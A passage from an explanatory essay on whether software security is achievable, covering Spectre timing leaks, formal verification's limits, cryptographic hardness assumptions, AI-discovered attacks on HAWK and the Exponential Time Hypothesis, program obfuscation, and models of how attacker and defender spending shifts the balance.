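Spectre is a family of attacks that exploit the way processors save time. When a processor has to wait for data, it guesses what the program will do next and starts on that work. If the guess was wrong, it throws the results away. The corrected `read4`, which has a proof, can still leak data in this way:

1. The attacker sends many valid positions, so the processor comes to expect that the check `i > n - 4` will let the program continue.
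2. The attacker then sends a position far beyond the end of the message. While the processor waits for the value of n, it guesses that the position is valid and reads the bytes there. Suppose the first one is part of someone's password.
3. Suppose also that the server's next step is to use this byte to pick an entry from a table. The processor fetches that entry into its cache, a small, fast memory for recently used data.
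4. The value of n arrives and the processor discards its work. `read4` returns an error, exactly as its specification requires. But the table entry stays in the cache.
5. The attacker measures how long it takes to fetch each entry in the table. The fastest one reveals the secret byte.

The mathematical model has no cache and no guessing, so in the model `read4` still reads nothing outside the message, even though the physical processor did read the secret. Similarly, seL4's confidentiality theorem doesn't cover timing, so Spectre didn't refute it when researchers revealed the attack in 2018. But people who want to keep a secret need to protect it from leaks through every channel, including timing.

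New Spectre variants keep appearing. Kovacs (2026), in *New Spectre v2 Variant Exposes Intel, AMD, Arm CPUs to Data Leaks*, describes one from September that targets just-in-time compilers in browsers and operating-system kernels. Processors with simpler instruction sets are also vulnerable. SC Media's *Spectre vulnerabilities found on commercial RISC-V chips* (2026) reports that researchers demonstrated all the major variants on RISC-V processors and read a Linux kernel's memory at 338 bytes a second. The RISC-V theorems about the 123 libraries don't rule out such leaks.

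Some leaks are much slower. Cloudflare, an internet infrastructure company, runs many customers' programs on the same machines. The Hacker News' *Cloudflare Workers Spectre Attack Leaks JWT From Co-Located Worker at 12 Bits/Second* (2026) reports that researchers used one program to steal a login token from another at up to 12 bits a second, and that Cloudflare has since blocked the attack. At that speed, a gigabyte would take about 21 years to copy, but a 256-bit encryption key would take only about 21 seconds.

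### What better code and better chips can repair

Programmers can fix the simplest timing leaks themselves. The mail server leaked passwords because it stopped comparing at the first wrong character. This version always does the same amount of work:

```
same(a, b):            (a and b are 12 characters long)
    d = 0
    for k from 0 to 11:
        d = d OR (a[k] XOR b[k])
    return (d is 0)
```

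XOR gives 0 only if two characters are equal, and OR preserves any earlier difference, so d is 0 at the end only if all 12 characters match. The running time doesn't depend on where the first wrong character is. Programmers call this constant-time code, which means that its secrets don't affect which instructions it runs or which memory addresses it uses.

A compiler can undo this work by putting the early exit back in. Bhargavan acknowledges that libcrux has this problem. Its developers follow careful coding practices, but don't prove anything about the timing of the compiled program. A proof about the machine code would cover any changes the compiler made, but it would still assume that the processor takes the same time whatever the secret is. Constant-time code suits only small pieces of software, such as encryption routines, because most programs have to make decisions based on private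 data.

*SpecIBT* (2026) presents a formally verified defense against some Spectre variants. It attributes many failures of earlier defenses to programming mistakes, bad trade-offs between security and speed, and unclear or overly optimistic assumptions. For example, defenders assumed that if the processor kept separate records for the kernel and for ordinary programs, attackers couldn't influence its guesses about the kernel. Attackers then found ways to use the kernel's own code to train the processor to make the guesses they wanted.

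Chip designers can also use formal verification. Böhme (2025), in *How to Solve Cybersecurity Once and For All*, describes Zenbleed, a 2023 bug in AMD's Zen 2 processors that formal verification might have prevented. It allowed a program to read data that other programs on the same machine were copying or comparing, even across virtual machines. A proof that the chip's circuits carry out every instruction correctly should rule out bugs like this. To rule out Spectre as well, the specification would have to limit what the chip reveals through timing. A proof that treats each bit as simply 0 or 1 cannot rule out Rowhammer, because Rowhammer's bit flips come from electric charge leaking out of memory cells.

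Defenders can avoid some of these problems by choosing different hardware. Simple processors that don't execute instructions speculatively aren't vulnerable to Spectre, and if a machine runs only its owner's programs, outsiders can't run their own program to hammer its memory. Both options use some of the cost budget c, through slower processing or extra machines.

### How far down can an attacker go?

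Generalizing from cases like these, Marcel Böhme argues that an attacker can always exploit a wrong assumption, a detail that the model leaves out, or a property that nobody knew was necessary. His *Fundamental Challenges in Cybersecurity and a Philosophy of Vulnerability-Guided Hardening* describes an infinite regress of trust, in which each guarantee depends on some other component that an attacker could target. In one of its examples, researchers listed nine assumptions behind two security architectures with formal proofs and found an attack through every one.

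No number of examples can show that an attacker can always exploit something the model leaves out. Every model leaves things out, but most of these, such as the color of the mail server's case, are useless to an attacker. The attacker needs an omitted effect that they can cause or observe, that gives them access to the mail, and that they can exploit within the budget A. Böhme's argument makes it likely that such effects exist for a large system and a generous enough budget, but it doesn't show that one exists for every useful system and every realistic budget.

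The number of layers a program depends on is finite. Under the program are the compiler's output, the runtime, the operating system, the processor and the memory chips, and under those is physics. The practical question is whether each layer is a smaller target than the one above it and harder to attack.

In software, proofs usually reduce the amount of code that must be trusted. HACL*'s proofs left 1,800 lines of generated code to worry about, plus the compilers and a few other tools, and seL4's researchers removed the compiler from their list of assumptions. The remaining components tend to be shared, so a flaw in Lean's runtime endangered every Lean program, and a single repair protects them all.

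Even a malicious compiler is less of a problem than it once was. The computer scientist Ken Thompson described a compiler that secretly adds a vulnerability to other programs and copies this behavior into new versions of itself, while its own source code shows no sign of it. A defender who tried to prove that the resulting machine code was secure would fail, and so would learn that something was wrong without having to inspect the compiler.

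Modern processors are a much larger target. They have billions of transistors, their designs are mostly secret, and owners can't replace a faulty circuit with a download. Lohn's phrase "the smaller job of protecting the assumptions" describes the software layers well, but it is doubtful that it fits the hardware. But attacking hardware is usually harder than attacking software, because the attacker normally has to get a program onto the machine first. Researchers have carried out versions of Rowhammer and Spectre over a network, but only very slowly or under special conditions.

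Böhme counts seL4 and CompCert among the most secure systems ever built, and doesn't conclude that defense is futile. He recommends proving a system secure, attacking it anyway, correcting any errors the attack reveals in the model, and then proving it secure again. He also prefers to measure security by how much effort an attack takes. For several years, hackers could remove Apple's restrictions from a new iPhone within weeks. By 2022, hackers who could read and write the kernel's memory, which had once been enough, still needed eight more months of work.

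These figures are for human hackers, and a much more capable attacker might need far less time. The cycle of attack and repair also depends on defenders finding each attack before somebody uses it against them. A proof doesn't have this weakness within its scope, so it makes sense to prove as much as possible and rely on the cycle only for the proof's assumptions.

### Is formal verification overrated?

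Hatfield-Dodds, who has maintained the popular software-testing tool Hypothesis, makes the skeptical case in *Formal Verification is Overrated* (2024). Hatfield-Dodds distinguishes four levels: the properties people want, the specification, the program and reality. There is a substantial gap between each level and the next.

The talk is mainly about claims in AI safety. One proposal is to combine a model of the world with a definition of safety, and then prove that an AI is safe according to both. Hatfield-Dodds objects that this only moves the problem to showing that the model of the world is accurate enough, and would rather spend the time thinking directly about what could go wrong. Another proposal would require machines that make DNA to prove that each sequence is safe for humans. Hatfield-Dodds thinks this would take something like a thousand years of progress in microbiology.

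These are strong objections to proofs about AI systems or living things. They are much weaker against a proof about a mail server, because that proof needs a model of a processor and its incoming messages but no model of human biology. Hatfield-Dodds likes formal verification and broadly supports using AI to write verified software, so the disagreement with people who want to verify mail servers is mostly about how much to promise.

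A proof that guaranteed only a narrow property would still be very useful. According to Böhme, undefined behavior causes 72% of the exploits caught in real use, 86% of critical vulnerabilities in Android and 70% of those in Chrome. Undefined behavior is any operation for which a programming language sets no rules, such as writing past the end of an array in C. Most of it violates memory safety, which is easy to specify, and a proof can rule out these violations without describing what the program is for. Attacks wouldn't fall by 72%, because attackers would turn to other flaws or steal passwords, but they would lose what has been their most common way to take over a computer remotely.

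The guarantee also helps protect the hardware. An attacker who can only send messages to the mail server would normally have to take over a program on the machine before hammering its memory or spying on its cache. If a proof rules out that takeover, it prevents most hardware attacks. Browsers and cloud servers benefit less, because they are meant to run strangers' programs.

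## Where security rests on unproved facts about computation

Passwords travel to the mail server over cables that other people control. Anyone who reads a password on the way can log in as the user, even if the server and its hardware are flawless. Encryption prevents this, but nearly all encryption depends on a hardness assumption, an unproved belief that nobody can solve a particular computational problem quickly.

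The view that security is a fixed feature of computation is literally true of cryptography. Builders can get around undecidability by choosing a different program, but if no problem is hard in the way cryptography needs, no program will let anyone send a secret to a stranger over a tapped line. A lot of the optimistic case depends on cryptography, because it was Wei Dai's one exception to the rule that security favors the attacker.

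### Easy to compute, hard to reverse

Real mail servers store f(x) instead of the password x, where f is a scrambling function. When a visitor sends a password, the server scrambles it and compares the result with the stored value. A thief who copies the stored values still has to find a password that scrambles to one of them.

The function f is one-way if it meets two conditions:

- **Easy to compute:** an algorithm computes f(x) in polynomial time, which means that the number of steps is at most some fixed power of the length of x.
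- **Hard to reverse:** pick a random x with n bits and give f(x) to any polynomial-time algorithm, which may make random choices. As n grows, its chance of finding any input that scrambles to f(x) falls below 1/n, 1/n², 1/n³ and so on for every power.

Many functions look one-way, including the multiplication of two large prime numbers, but nobody has proved that a one-way function exists. Such a proof would settle the P versus NP problem. P consists of the yes-or-no questions that an algorithm can answer in polynomial time. NP consists of those for which an algorithm can quickly check the evidence for a "yes", such as a completed Sudoku. Every question in P is also in NP, and most researchers believe that some questions in NP are not in P.

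Suppose that P equals NP, and that a thief has y, the result of scrambling a 128-bit password with a known function f that is easy to compute. The thief first asks whether f(x) = y for some x that starts with 0. This question is in NP because a proposed x can be checked by computing f(x), so the thief can answer it quickly. If the answer is yes, the thief next asks about passwords that start with 00, and otherwise about those that start with 10. After 128 questions the thief has a working password, whereas trying every password could take 2¹²⁸ attempts. The same method would reverse any function that is easy to compute, so if one-way functions exist, P can't equal NP.

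Nobody knows whether secure ciphers must exist if P differs from NP. If P differs from NP, every fast algorithm fails on some cases of some NP problem, but those cases could be so rare that nobody runs into one. A cipher is secure only if almost every randomly chosen key is hard to find. The user also has to know the key, so somebody must be able to produce hard cases together with their solutions.

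### Impagliazzo's five worlds

In *A Personal View of Average-Case Complexity* (1995), the computer scientist Russell Impagliazzo described five worlds that are consistent with what people can prove. Nobody knows which one we live in.

| World | What is true there | Defenses available |
|---|---|---|
| Algorithmica | P equals NP, or nearly enough | Only those that need no hardness assumption |
| Heuristica | NP has hard cases, but random cases are easy | The same |
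| Pessiland | Random cases can be hard, but one-way functions don't exist | The same |
| Minicrypt | One-way functions exist, but public-key encryption doesn't | Also scrambled passwords, digital signatures, and encryption with short shared keys |
| Cryptomania | Public-key encryption exists | Also private messages between strangers |

In public-key encryption, the recipient publishes one key, which anyone can use to encrypt messages, and keeps secret a second key that decrypts them. Browsers use public-key methods whenever they set up a private connection to a website they have never visited.

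Algorithmica, the world where P equals NP, would be bad for privacy but could help defenders. People there could efficiently find a proof of any theorem that has a reasonably short one, as Lance Fortnow points out in *Another Step Towards Optiland* (Computational Complexity, 2026). This includes theorems like "this server never reads outside its memory". Attackers could find exploits just as easily, but defenders could look for them before shipping the program. Pessiland seems like the worst world to live in, because people there have neither cryptography nor a general method for finding proofs.

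Fortnow thinks AI is taking us somewhere better, which he calls Optiland, where people get most of the benefits of P = NP and keep their cryptography. The AI-written proofs about Signal and the 123 libraries are a good example, since finding them didn't require a fast algorithm for all of NP.

Digital signatures, which protect software updates, are still possible in Minicrypt. In 1979 Leslie Lamport showed how to make them from any one-way function. To sign one bit, a software company picks two random secrets in advance and publishes the scrambled form of each. It reveals the first secret to sign 0 and the second to sign 1. Anyone can scramble the revealed secret and check that it matches the published value, but a forger would have to reverse the function. Signing a 256-bit fingerprint of an update takes 512 secrets. At 32 bytes each, the published values take up 16 kilobytes and can be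 used for only one signature.

Later schemes can sign many messages with one small public key, and NIST standardized one of them in 2024. Its signatures are at least 8 kilobytes, compared with 64 bytes for a common elliptic-curve type, but the extra size hardly matters for an update of several hundred megabytes.

People in Minicrypt could no longer talk privately with strangers. A new user could still log in to the mail server by signing a random number from the server, but eavesdroppers could read their mail. To keep it private, the user and the server would have to share a key in advance, or each share a key with a go-between, who could then read everything.

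### Defenses that need no assumption

Some encryption would survive even in Algorithmica. Suppose that a user and the mail server share a long list of random bits, called a one-time pad. To encrypt a message, the user XORs each bit with the next unused bit of the pad. An eavesdropper sees a string that could stand for any message of the same length, because exactly one pad would turn each possible message into that string, and all pads are equally likely. No amount of computing can therefore reveal which message was sent. Claude Shannon proved this in the 1940s, and also proved that perfect secrecy requires a key at least as long as the message. Reusing the pad destroys this secrecy, because XORing two encrypted messages cancels out the pad and leaves the XOR of the originals.

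A one-time pad doesn't prevent tampering. Somebody who knows that a message starts with "pay 100" can flip the bits that turn the 1 into a 9. Mark Wegman and Lawrence Carter published a remedy in 1981. In a simple version, the message is a number m smaller than a large prime p, and the two sides share random numbers a and b. The sender attaches a tag:

$$t = a \cdot m + b \pmod p$$

An attacker who sees m and t learns nothing about a, because for every possible a there is exactly one b that fits. To replace m with a different message m′, the attacker needs a tag t′ such that t′ − t = a(m′ − m). For any tag the attacker chooses, only one value of a satisfies this equation, so the forgery succeeds with probability 1/p. If p is 2¹²⁷ − 1, that is about 1 in 1.7 × 10³⁸, however intelligent the attacker is. The next message needs a new b but can use the same a.

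Storage is no longer much of an obstacle. If a user exchanges a megabyte of mail a day, a one-terabyte drive of random bits would last about 2,700 years. But somebody has to deliver the drive, and both sides have to keep its contents secret. This could work for an embassy, but not for a person buying from a website for the first time.

A program's internal correctness doesn't depend on hardness assumptions either. If somebody proved that P equals NP, the corrected `read4` would still never read outside its message. The odds of guessing a random password at the login prompt would also stay the same, because the attacker can only submit guesses and the server only accepts or rejects each one.

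But an attacker can still compromise a correct program if the cryptography it relies on is broken. Suppose the mail server installs any update that carries its developer's signature. In the first three worlds, an attacker could forge the signature and replace the proved server with a different one. To prevent this, the owner would have to install updates by hand or share a Wegman–Carter key with the developer in advance.

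### HAWK and the cost of a shorter key

An attack can weaken a scheme without making it useless. HAWK was a digital signature scheme that its designers hoped would resist quantum computers, and NIST was considering it as a standard. Its security relied, roughly, on the difficulty of working out how to rotate one lattice (a regular grid of points in many dimensions) onto another.

Anthropic's *Discovering cryptographic weaknesses with Claude* (2026) reports that the company's model Mythos Preview found a much better attack on HAWK in 60 hours, at a cost of about $100,000, after experts had reviewed HAWK for two years. The model found a symmetry in HAWK's lattice that nobody had exploited. Earlier researchers had proved that such a symmetry would allow an attack if anyone could find it efficiently. The researcher who worked with the model wasn't an expert on lattices, and mostly advised it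 on project management.

The attack roughly halves HAWK's key strength. For HAWK-256, the smallest version, the expected work fell from 2⁶⁴ steps to 2³⁸, a factor of 67 million. Larger versions are still impractical to break, and doubling the key size would restore the original security. But larger keys would reduce HAWK's efficiency, which was its main attraction, and its designers withdrew it the day after the announcement.

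An attacker with a billion machines, each trying a billion keys a second, would need 11 trillion years to try all 2¹²⁸ possible 128-bit keys. An attack that halved the exponent would need only 2⁶⁴ steps of the same kind, which would take 18 seconds. Against a 256-bit key, the improved attack would again take 11 trillion years. In AES, the standard cipher for encrypting data with a shared key, the longer key requires 14 rounds of scrambling instead of 10, or about 40% more work for the user.

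The right response depends on how the attacker's work grows with the key length k:

| Steps in the best attack | Key length that requires 2¹²⁸ steps |
|---|---|
| 2ᵏ | 128 bits |
| 2^(k/2) | 256 bits |
| 2^√k | 16,384 bits |
| k³ | 7 trillion bits, or about 870 gigabytes |

Defenders can tolerate the first three rows, though the third would be a nuisance, but not the last, because honest users also have to process the whole key. So cryptographers can accept large improvements in attacks as long as the work an attack requires still grows much faster than any fixed power of k.

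Mythos Preview also improved an attack on a weakened version of AES with 7 of its 10 rounds. The new attack is 200 to 800 times faster than the previous best, but it still needs about 2⁸⁹ operations, and the attacker must first get the user to encrypt 2¹⁰⁵ chosen messages. The cryptographer Matthew Green, in *Some notes about Anthropic's new results* (2026), considers this a much smaller advance than the HAWK attack and expects attacks on public-key schemes to keep improving more than attacks on shared-key ciphers. Designers of shared-key ciphers can make them as messy as they like. A public-key scheme needs a neat mathematical structure to give the owner of the secret key a shortcut, and an attacker may find a shortcut in the same structure. People have found only a handful of suitable structures, and few experts have studied each one.

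### AI refutes the Exponential Time Hypothesis

Another surprise came from 3-SAT, a standard problem in NP. An instance is a list of conditions on variables that can be true or false. Each condition has at most three parts joined by "or", such as "x or y or not z". The task is to find values that satisfy every condition. With n variables, there are 2ⁿ combinations to try.

Algorithms for 3-SAT that are faster than trying every assignment have existed for decades. As of August 2026, the fastest known takes about 1.307ⁿ steps, or 2^(0.386n), according to the problem list *Solve 3-SAT faster than O(1.307^n)*. In 1999, Impagliazzo and Ramamohan Paturi proposed the Exponential Time Hypothesis (ETH), which would limit further progress. It states that, for some constant c above zero, every algorithm for 3-SAT needs at least 2^(cn) steps.

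The hypothesis is false. In October 2026 OpenAI released an algorithm that an AI model had found, with a proof in Lean. Lance Fortnow gives its running time in Computational Complexity's *The Exponential Time Refutation* (2026). Apart from a factor that grows only polynomially, it is:

$$2^{O\left(n \log\log n / \sqrt{\log n}\right)}$$

The fraction log log n / √(log n) shrinks very slowly toward zero as n grows, so the exponent eventually drops below cn for any c > 0. Anthropic's *A $2^{o(n)}$ Time Algorithm for 3-SAT* (2026) presents a similar result, also formalized in Lean. An internal Claude model found the core algorithm on October 16 without human input. Mathematicians posted simpler proofs within days, and *An elementary refutation of ETH* (Cook, 2026) reported another simplification a month later.

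The new 3-SAT algorithm leaves P versus NP open because its running time is still far from polynomial. It also doesn't speed up every problem in NP. Fortnow points out that it doesn't help with the traveling salesman problem, because translating that problem into 3-SAT adds too many variables. For the same reason, it doesn't help break most ciphers.

### From a cipher to 3-SAT

Suppose that an attacker has a message and its encrypted form and wants the k-bit key. The cipher is a circuit of s gates, each of which combines one or two bits. The attacker can turn the search for the key into a 3-SAT problem:

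1. Create a variable for each bit of the key and for the output of each gate.
2. For each gate, write conditions that force its output to be correct. If z should be "x and y", the conditions are "x or not z", "y or not z" and "z or not x or not y".
3. Fill in the known bits of the message and its encrypted form.
4. Solve the problem. Any solution includes a key that encrypts this message correctly. (A second message can rule out the wrong keys if several fit.)

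A cipher with s gates and k key bits gives s + k variables, which is roughly s because there are many more gates than key bits. The new algorithm therefore takes 2^o(s) steps, where o(s) grows more slowly than s. Trying every key takes about 2^k steps.

If s grows in proportion to k, say s = 100k, the new algorithm must be faster than trying every key once k is large enough, and the cipher loses its exponential security. This doesn't follow if s grows faster than k. For a cipher with about k log k gates, the exponent in OpenAI's bound grows like k √(log k) log log k. This grows faster than k, so the bound eventually exceeds the time needed to try every key.

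The gap is even wider at real key lengths. AES-128 has a 128-bit key, so trying every key takes 2^128 attempts. Its circuit has roughly 30,000 gates. An attack based on the old 3-SAT record would take about 2^11,600 steps, and the new formula gives about 2^30,000 if we set its unknown constant to 1 and use base-2 logarithms.

Szeider calculated in *OpenAI's claimed refutation of ETH* that OpenAI's algorithm just tries every combination unless a problem has at least 2^131,071 variables and conditions. The observable universe has only about 2²⁶⁶ atoms. Fortnow predicts that no version of the algorithm will beat the solvers people already use, which guess some of the values and learn a new condition from each contradiction. Those solvers are very good at many practical problems, but they don't break full AES either.

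For some schemes, s does grow in proportion to the size of the problem. *Conditional Subexponential Attacks on Structured Learning with Errors* (Smart, 2026) presents an attack that ChatGPT worked out with a lot of prompting from the cryptographer Nigel Smart. It targets Ring-LWE, a lattice problem in which the attacker must recover a secret from equations with small random errors. If the secret consists of zeros and ones and the errors are small enough, the attack takes subexponential time. But it depends on the same kind of 3-SAT algorithm, and the document identifies no realistic key size at which it would be worth using.

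### How far to trust the remaining assumptions

The refutation of ETH probably matters more as evidence about experts' beliefs than as an attack. *3SUM and APSP and ETH, Oh My!* (Computational Complexity, 2026) includes a note Bill Gasarch had written two years earlier on why people believed ETH and two other hypotheses. The other two concerned finding three numbers in a list that add up to zero, and finding the shortest routes between all pairs of points in a network. His main evidence for all three was that many people had looked for faster algorithms without success. AI then refuted all three within a month.

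People believe that factoring is hard for much the same reason, so these results should make them less confident. Another of Gasarch's reasons for believing that P differs from NP was that a fast algorithm for 3-SAT would give fast algorithms for everything in NP. Nobody has shown that a fast algorithm for factoring, or for the lattice problems that cryptographers use, would do the same.

But the refuted hypotheses were unusually easy to refute, because even a tiny speedup was enough. The number of steps fell from about n² to n^1.9992 for the list problem, and from n³ to n^2.9995 for the network problem. An improvement that small would hardly matter to a cryptographer, who could compensate by making the keys slightly longer.

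A proof that P ≠ NP may be near. Parekh (2026) reports in *AI* that Anthropic and OpenAI have both proved an algebraic relative, VP ≠ VNP, and quotes the computer scientist Scott Aaronson as saying that a proof of P ≠ NP "is not far". Fortnow, however, thinks it will take new techniques that AI won't come up with on its own. Such a proof wouldn't show that factoring is hard, or even that one-way functions exist.

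A more worrying result for cryptographers came at the end of November. A large quantum computer, if anyone builds one, could quickly break RSA and elliptic-curve cryptography, the public-key methods in use for decades. NIST therefore chose replacements, and the main ones rely on the lattice problems Ring-LWE and Module-LWE. *Now It Can Be Told* (Aaronson, 2026) reports that an Anthropic model found a quantum algorithm that solves these problems in quasi-polynomial time, which is only a little slower than polynomial.

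Aaronson doesn't consider this an immediate danger. The attack needs a quantum computer that doesn't exist yet and would be impractically slow even on one. People also generally use the new schemes together with older ones, so an attacker would have to break both.

The algorithm exploits the extra structure that keeps keys short in these schemes. Lattice problems without that structure still seem to be hard, and Aaronson had asked at the time why NIST would "dance on the ledge" instead of accepting larger keys. The larger keys are a noticeable but manageable burden. A public key takes 800 bytes in the smallest version of NIST's lattice encryption standard and about 9,600 bytes in FrodoKEM, which avoids the structure.

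On December 2, three US government offices announced that AI companies had disclosed discoveries affecting "some cryptographic systems currently in use", but said these posed no immediate and widespread threat (Matishak and Martin, 2026, *Feds*). The National Security Agency (NSA) told operators of the most sensitive government networks to speed up their move to quantum-resistant encryption. *NSA calls for immediate encryption upgrade after private warnings* (Sabin, 2026) reports that the agency is concerned that adversaries are already collecting encrypted data to unlock later. Despite its headline, *NSA Says AI Labs Have Broken Major Encryption Protocols* (Tangermann, 2026) notes that, as of December 3, no AI company had publicly announced a way to break RSA-type encryption with ordinary computers.

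Moving quickly to lattice schemes still makes sense days after an attack weakened them, because the attack requires a quantum computer, and anyone who had one could already break RSA. Combining the two kinds of scheme is safer than relying on either alone.

The problems so far are mostly in public-key schemes with a lot of mathematical structure, as Green would expect, and they are not evidence that we live in Algorithmica. If those schemes all failed, the world would look like Minicrypt, where developers could still sign updates and people who shared a key could still communicate privately.

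### Programs that run on an enemy's computer

Cryptography might also protect a program, such as a mail server on a rented machine, from the owner of the computer it runs on. Paul Christiano, an AI alignment researcher, considers an extreme case in *Secure homes for digital people* (2021). A digital person would be a mind that runs as software, and whoever controlled the hardware could copy that person and run the copies in horrible conditions. Christiano asks how digital people could keep control of their surroundings even if an enemy had their code.

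Ordinary encryption isn't enough, because a processor normally has to decrypt data before it can work on it. Fully homomorphic encryption lets a computer work on encrypted data, but the results are also encrypted, and somebody elsewhere has to hold the key. That isn't enough for Christiano's program, which needs to decide for itself what to reveal.

This calls for program obfuscation, which means rewriting a program so that it behaves as before but nobody can understand its internal workings. A simple example is a password checker that contains only f(x), so its owner can read all the code without learning x. A more general program could contain a secret key, keep its memory encrypted, and decrypt that memory only inside the obfuscated code.

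Ideally, someone who had the obfuscated program would learn nothing that they couldn't have learned by sending it inputs and reading the outputs. In 2001 Boaz Barak, Oded Goldreich and colleagues proved that no method can achieve this for every program. A simplified version of their counterexample is a program with two long random passwords, A and B, and a secret:

- If the input is A, it prints B.
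- If the input is another program, it runs that program on A for a limited time. If the result is B, it prints the secret.

Anyone who has the obfuscated code can make it print the secret by running it with its own code as input, however thoroughly that code is scrambled. Someone who can only send inputs to the program would have to guess a password to get it.

Like the undecidability results, this theorem is about a specially constructed program, and it doesn't rule out a weaker goal called indistinguishability obfuscation. This requires only that if two programs have the same size and give the same output on every input, nobody can efficiently tell their obfuscated versions apart. That doesn't obviously hide a key, but cryptographers can often show that an obfuscated program containing a key is indistinguishable from one that lacks the part of the key an attacker would need.

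In 2020 Aayush Jain, Huijia Lin and Amit Sahai showed how to achieve this goal under assumptions cryptographers had already studied, about elliptic curves, equations with random errors, and very simple generators of random-looking bits. A large quantum computer would break the elliptic-curve part. The refutation of ETH applies to the generators, because their circuits grow in proportion to their input. But the construction only needs attacks on the generators to take about 2^(n^ε) steps for some small constant ε, and the new 3-SAT algorithm takes far longer.

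Surprisingly, indistinguishability obfuscation would also be possible in Algorithmica, where P equals NP. An obfuscator could quickly find the alphabetically first program of a given size that behaves the same as the original. Two equivalent programs of the same size would both become that program, so nobody could tell which was the original. But Algorithmica has no one-way functions, so this obfuscation wouldn't keep keys or passwords secret. A digital person would therefore need hardness assumptions as well as obfuscation.

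For now, obfuscating even a small program this way takes far too much computing to be practical. Christiano expects it to eventually become practical for some digital people, but probably not for most. The cost budget c in maximum achievable security may therefore rule out a defense that the mathematics allows.

Obfuscation also doesn't prevent copying. Suppose an obfuscated mail server locks an account after ten wrong guesses. The owner of the hardware can save a copy, make nine guesses, restore the copy and start again. A million machines that each make a billion guesses a second could try every 12-character password in about 37 days, but trying every 16-character password would take them about 1.5 million years. Long random passwords would therefore protect the mail, but they wouldn't stop someone from making a digital person live the same day over and over.

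Christiano wants protection against this kind of rewinding too. A program can't provide it alone, because a restored copy has only the memory it had at the earlier point and so can't detect the rewind. The program would have to check with something the owner doesn't control, such as a group of outside computers that record its latest state and approve each step only once. These checks wouldn't stop the owner from switching the machine off.

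## How the balance shifts as attackers and defenders both spend more

Most software has not been proven secure, so defenders look for bugs to fix while attackers look for the same bugs to exploit. Whether attackers win depends a lot on how much the two sides spend, though people often say they are bound to win because they need only one bug and defenders have to fix them all.

### What the one-hole argument assumes

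Suppose the mail server has 20 holes, and an attacker has a 10% chance of finding any given one. The attacker's chance of finding at least one is 1 − 0.9²⁰, or 88%. If the defender closes 19 of the holes, that chance drops to 10%, so the defender can become much safer without closing them all.

Most real attackers have to search for holes and may miss some, so a program with one hole can be safer than a program with 20. The one-hole argument, that one hole is as bad as 20, would be right if the attacker were certain to find any hole the defender left. The definition of maximum achievable security deliberately includes this assumption, because it is based on the best attack that exists.

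The argument also assumes that one hole is enough to do the damage. If the server's owner has put several layers of defense around the mailboxes, the attacker needs a hole in every layer. If somebody is watching the system, the attacker also has to avoid notice at every step, while the defender needs to detect the attack only once.

The last assumption is that the defender can't close all the holes. This is true if the supply of holes is endless or the defender can afford to find only a few, but false if the program has 20 holes and the defender can find them all.

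### More spending helps attackers first

The offense-defense balance is how much a defender must spend to hold off an attacker who spends a given amount. Some earlier definitions treated it as a fixed ratio, so if an attacker needed $3 million to beat a $1 million defense, they would need $6 million to beat a $2 million one. Garfinkel and Dafoe (2019), in *How does the offense-defense balance scale?*, point out that the ratio can change as both sides spend more. A wall along half of a border does little good, because invaders can go around it. A wall along the whole border costs twice as much and may be far more than twice as effective.

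Their model of bug-hunting works in a similar way. A system has N vulnerabilities. The attacker spends A units of effort and the defender spends D, and each unit finds one vulnerability on average until there are none left. The attacker can use a vulnerability only if the defender hasn't found it. The expected number of usable vulnerabilities is then:

$$E[S] = \min(N, A) \times \frac{N - \min(N, D)}{N}$$

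When attackers and defenders increase their spending equally, the increase favors attack at first and defense later. Take a system with ten vulnerabilities. If both sides spend one unit, the attacker can expect 1 × 9/10 = 0.9 usable vulnerabilities. If both spend five units, the attacker can expect 5 × 5/10 = 2.5. If both spend nine, the expected number falls back to 0.9, and if both spend ten, it falls to zero.

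The formula also covers an attacker who can put in more effort than the defender. If the defender has found five of the ten vulnerabilities, the attacker needs two units of effort to expect one usable vulnerability. If the defender has found eight, the attacker needs five units. Once the defender has found all ten, the attacker can't find a usable vulnerability with any amount of effort.

Garfinkel and Dafoe give four conditions that together are enough to produce this pattern:

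- Defense wins at any point that the defender covers fully.
- With enough spending, the defender can cover every point fully.
- With less spending, the defender leaves gaps that an attacker can exploit.
- The whole attack fails if it fails at every point, but gets somewhere if it succeeds at even one.

Even if an attacker needs only one hole, defense can still win once both sides spend enough, because the last condition already accounts for that argument.

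The condition about covering every point is the most likely to fail. Garfinkel and Dafoe think it probably fails for a warship that shoots down missiles. If each interceptor stops its missile 90% of the time, ten interceptors facing ten missiles let one through on average, and a thousand facing a thousand let a hundred through. More spending on both sides keeps helping the attacker. Bugs are different because a fix is permanent, so the defender doesn't need to stop each attempt to exploit the bug separately.

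The bug-hunting model assumes that each side finds bugs independently of the other, that nobody adds new bugs, and that discoveries grow in proportion to effort. If the two sides tend to find the same bugs, for instance because they use similar tools, the defender does better than the model predicts. Garfinkel and Dafoe thought automated bug-finding might have this effect. They considered its short-term impact ambiguous, but expected defense to win decisively if tools ever let defenders find the great majority of bugs faster than programmers add new ones.

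### An illustration with 20 bugs

A slightly more realistic version allows for diminishing returns, because the last few bugs usually take longer to find than the first few. The numbers here are invented.

A program has 20 bugs. Each side spends effort x, which finds any given bug with probability 1 − e^(−λx), where λ measures how easy the bugs are to find. The defender searches first and removes every bug it finds, and then the attacker searches. The attacker can use a bug if the defender missed it and the attacker didn't, which has probability:

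$$e^{-\lambda x}\left(1 - e^{-\lambda x}\right)$$

The probability that attackers find a bug that defenders miss is largest when each side finds half of the bugs, at λx = ln 2 ≈ 0.69. It is then ½ × ½ = ¼ for each bug.

| Effort on each side (λx) | Bugs the defender finds | Usable bugs, on average | Chance of at least one usable bug |
|---|---|---|---|
| 0.1 | 10% | 1.7 | 83% |
| 0.69 | 50% | 5 | 99.7% |
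| 2 | 86% | 2.3 | 92% |
| 3 | 95% | 0.9 | 62% |
| 5 | 99.3% | 0.13 | 13% |
| 10 | 99.995% | 0.0009 | 0.09% |

The attacker's chances stay high for a long time as both sides increase their effort. A defender who has found 86% of the bugs is still worse off than when both sides had hardly started. But doubling the effort from 5 to 10 cuts the risk by a factor of more than a hundred, so a reader who looked only at the first three rows would probably conclude, wrongly, that defense is hopeless.

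Now suppose the attacker's budget is unlimited, so the attacker finds every bug the defender missed. If the defender's effort is 0.1, the attacker's chance rises from 83% to practically 100%. If the defender's effort is 5, it rises by less than a tenth of a percentage point, because there is probably nothing left to find. The defensibility hypothesis requires this second kind of security, which depends on the defender being able to find every kind of bug the attacker can, even if it takes the defender more work.

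### New code, missing patches and hidden bugs

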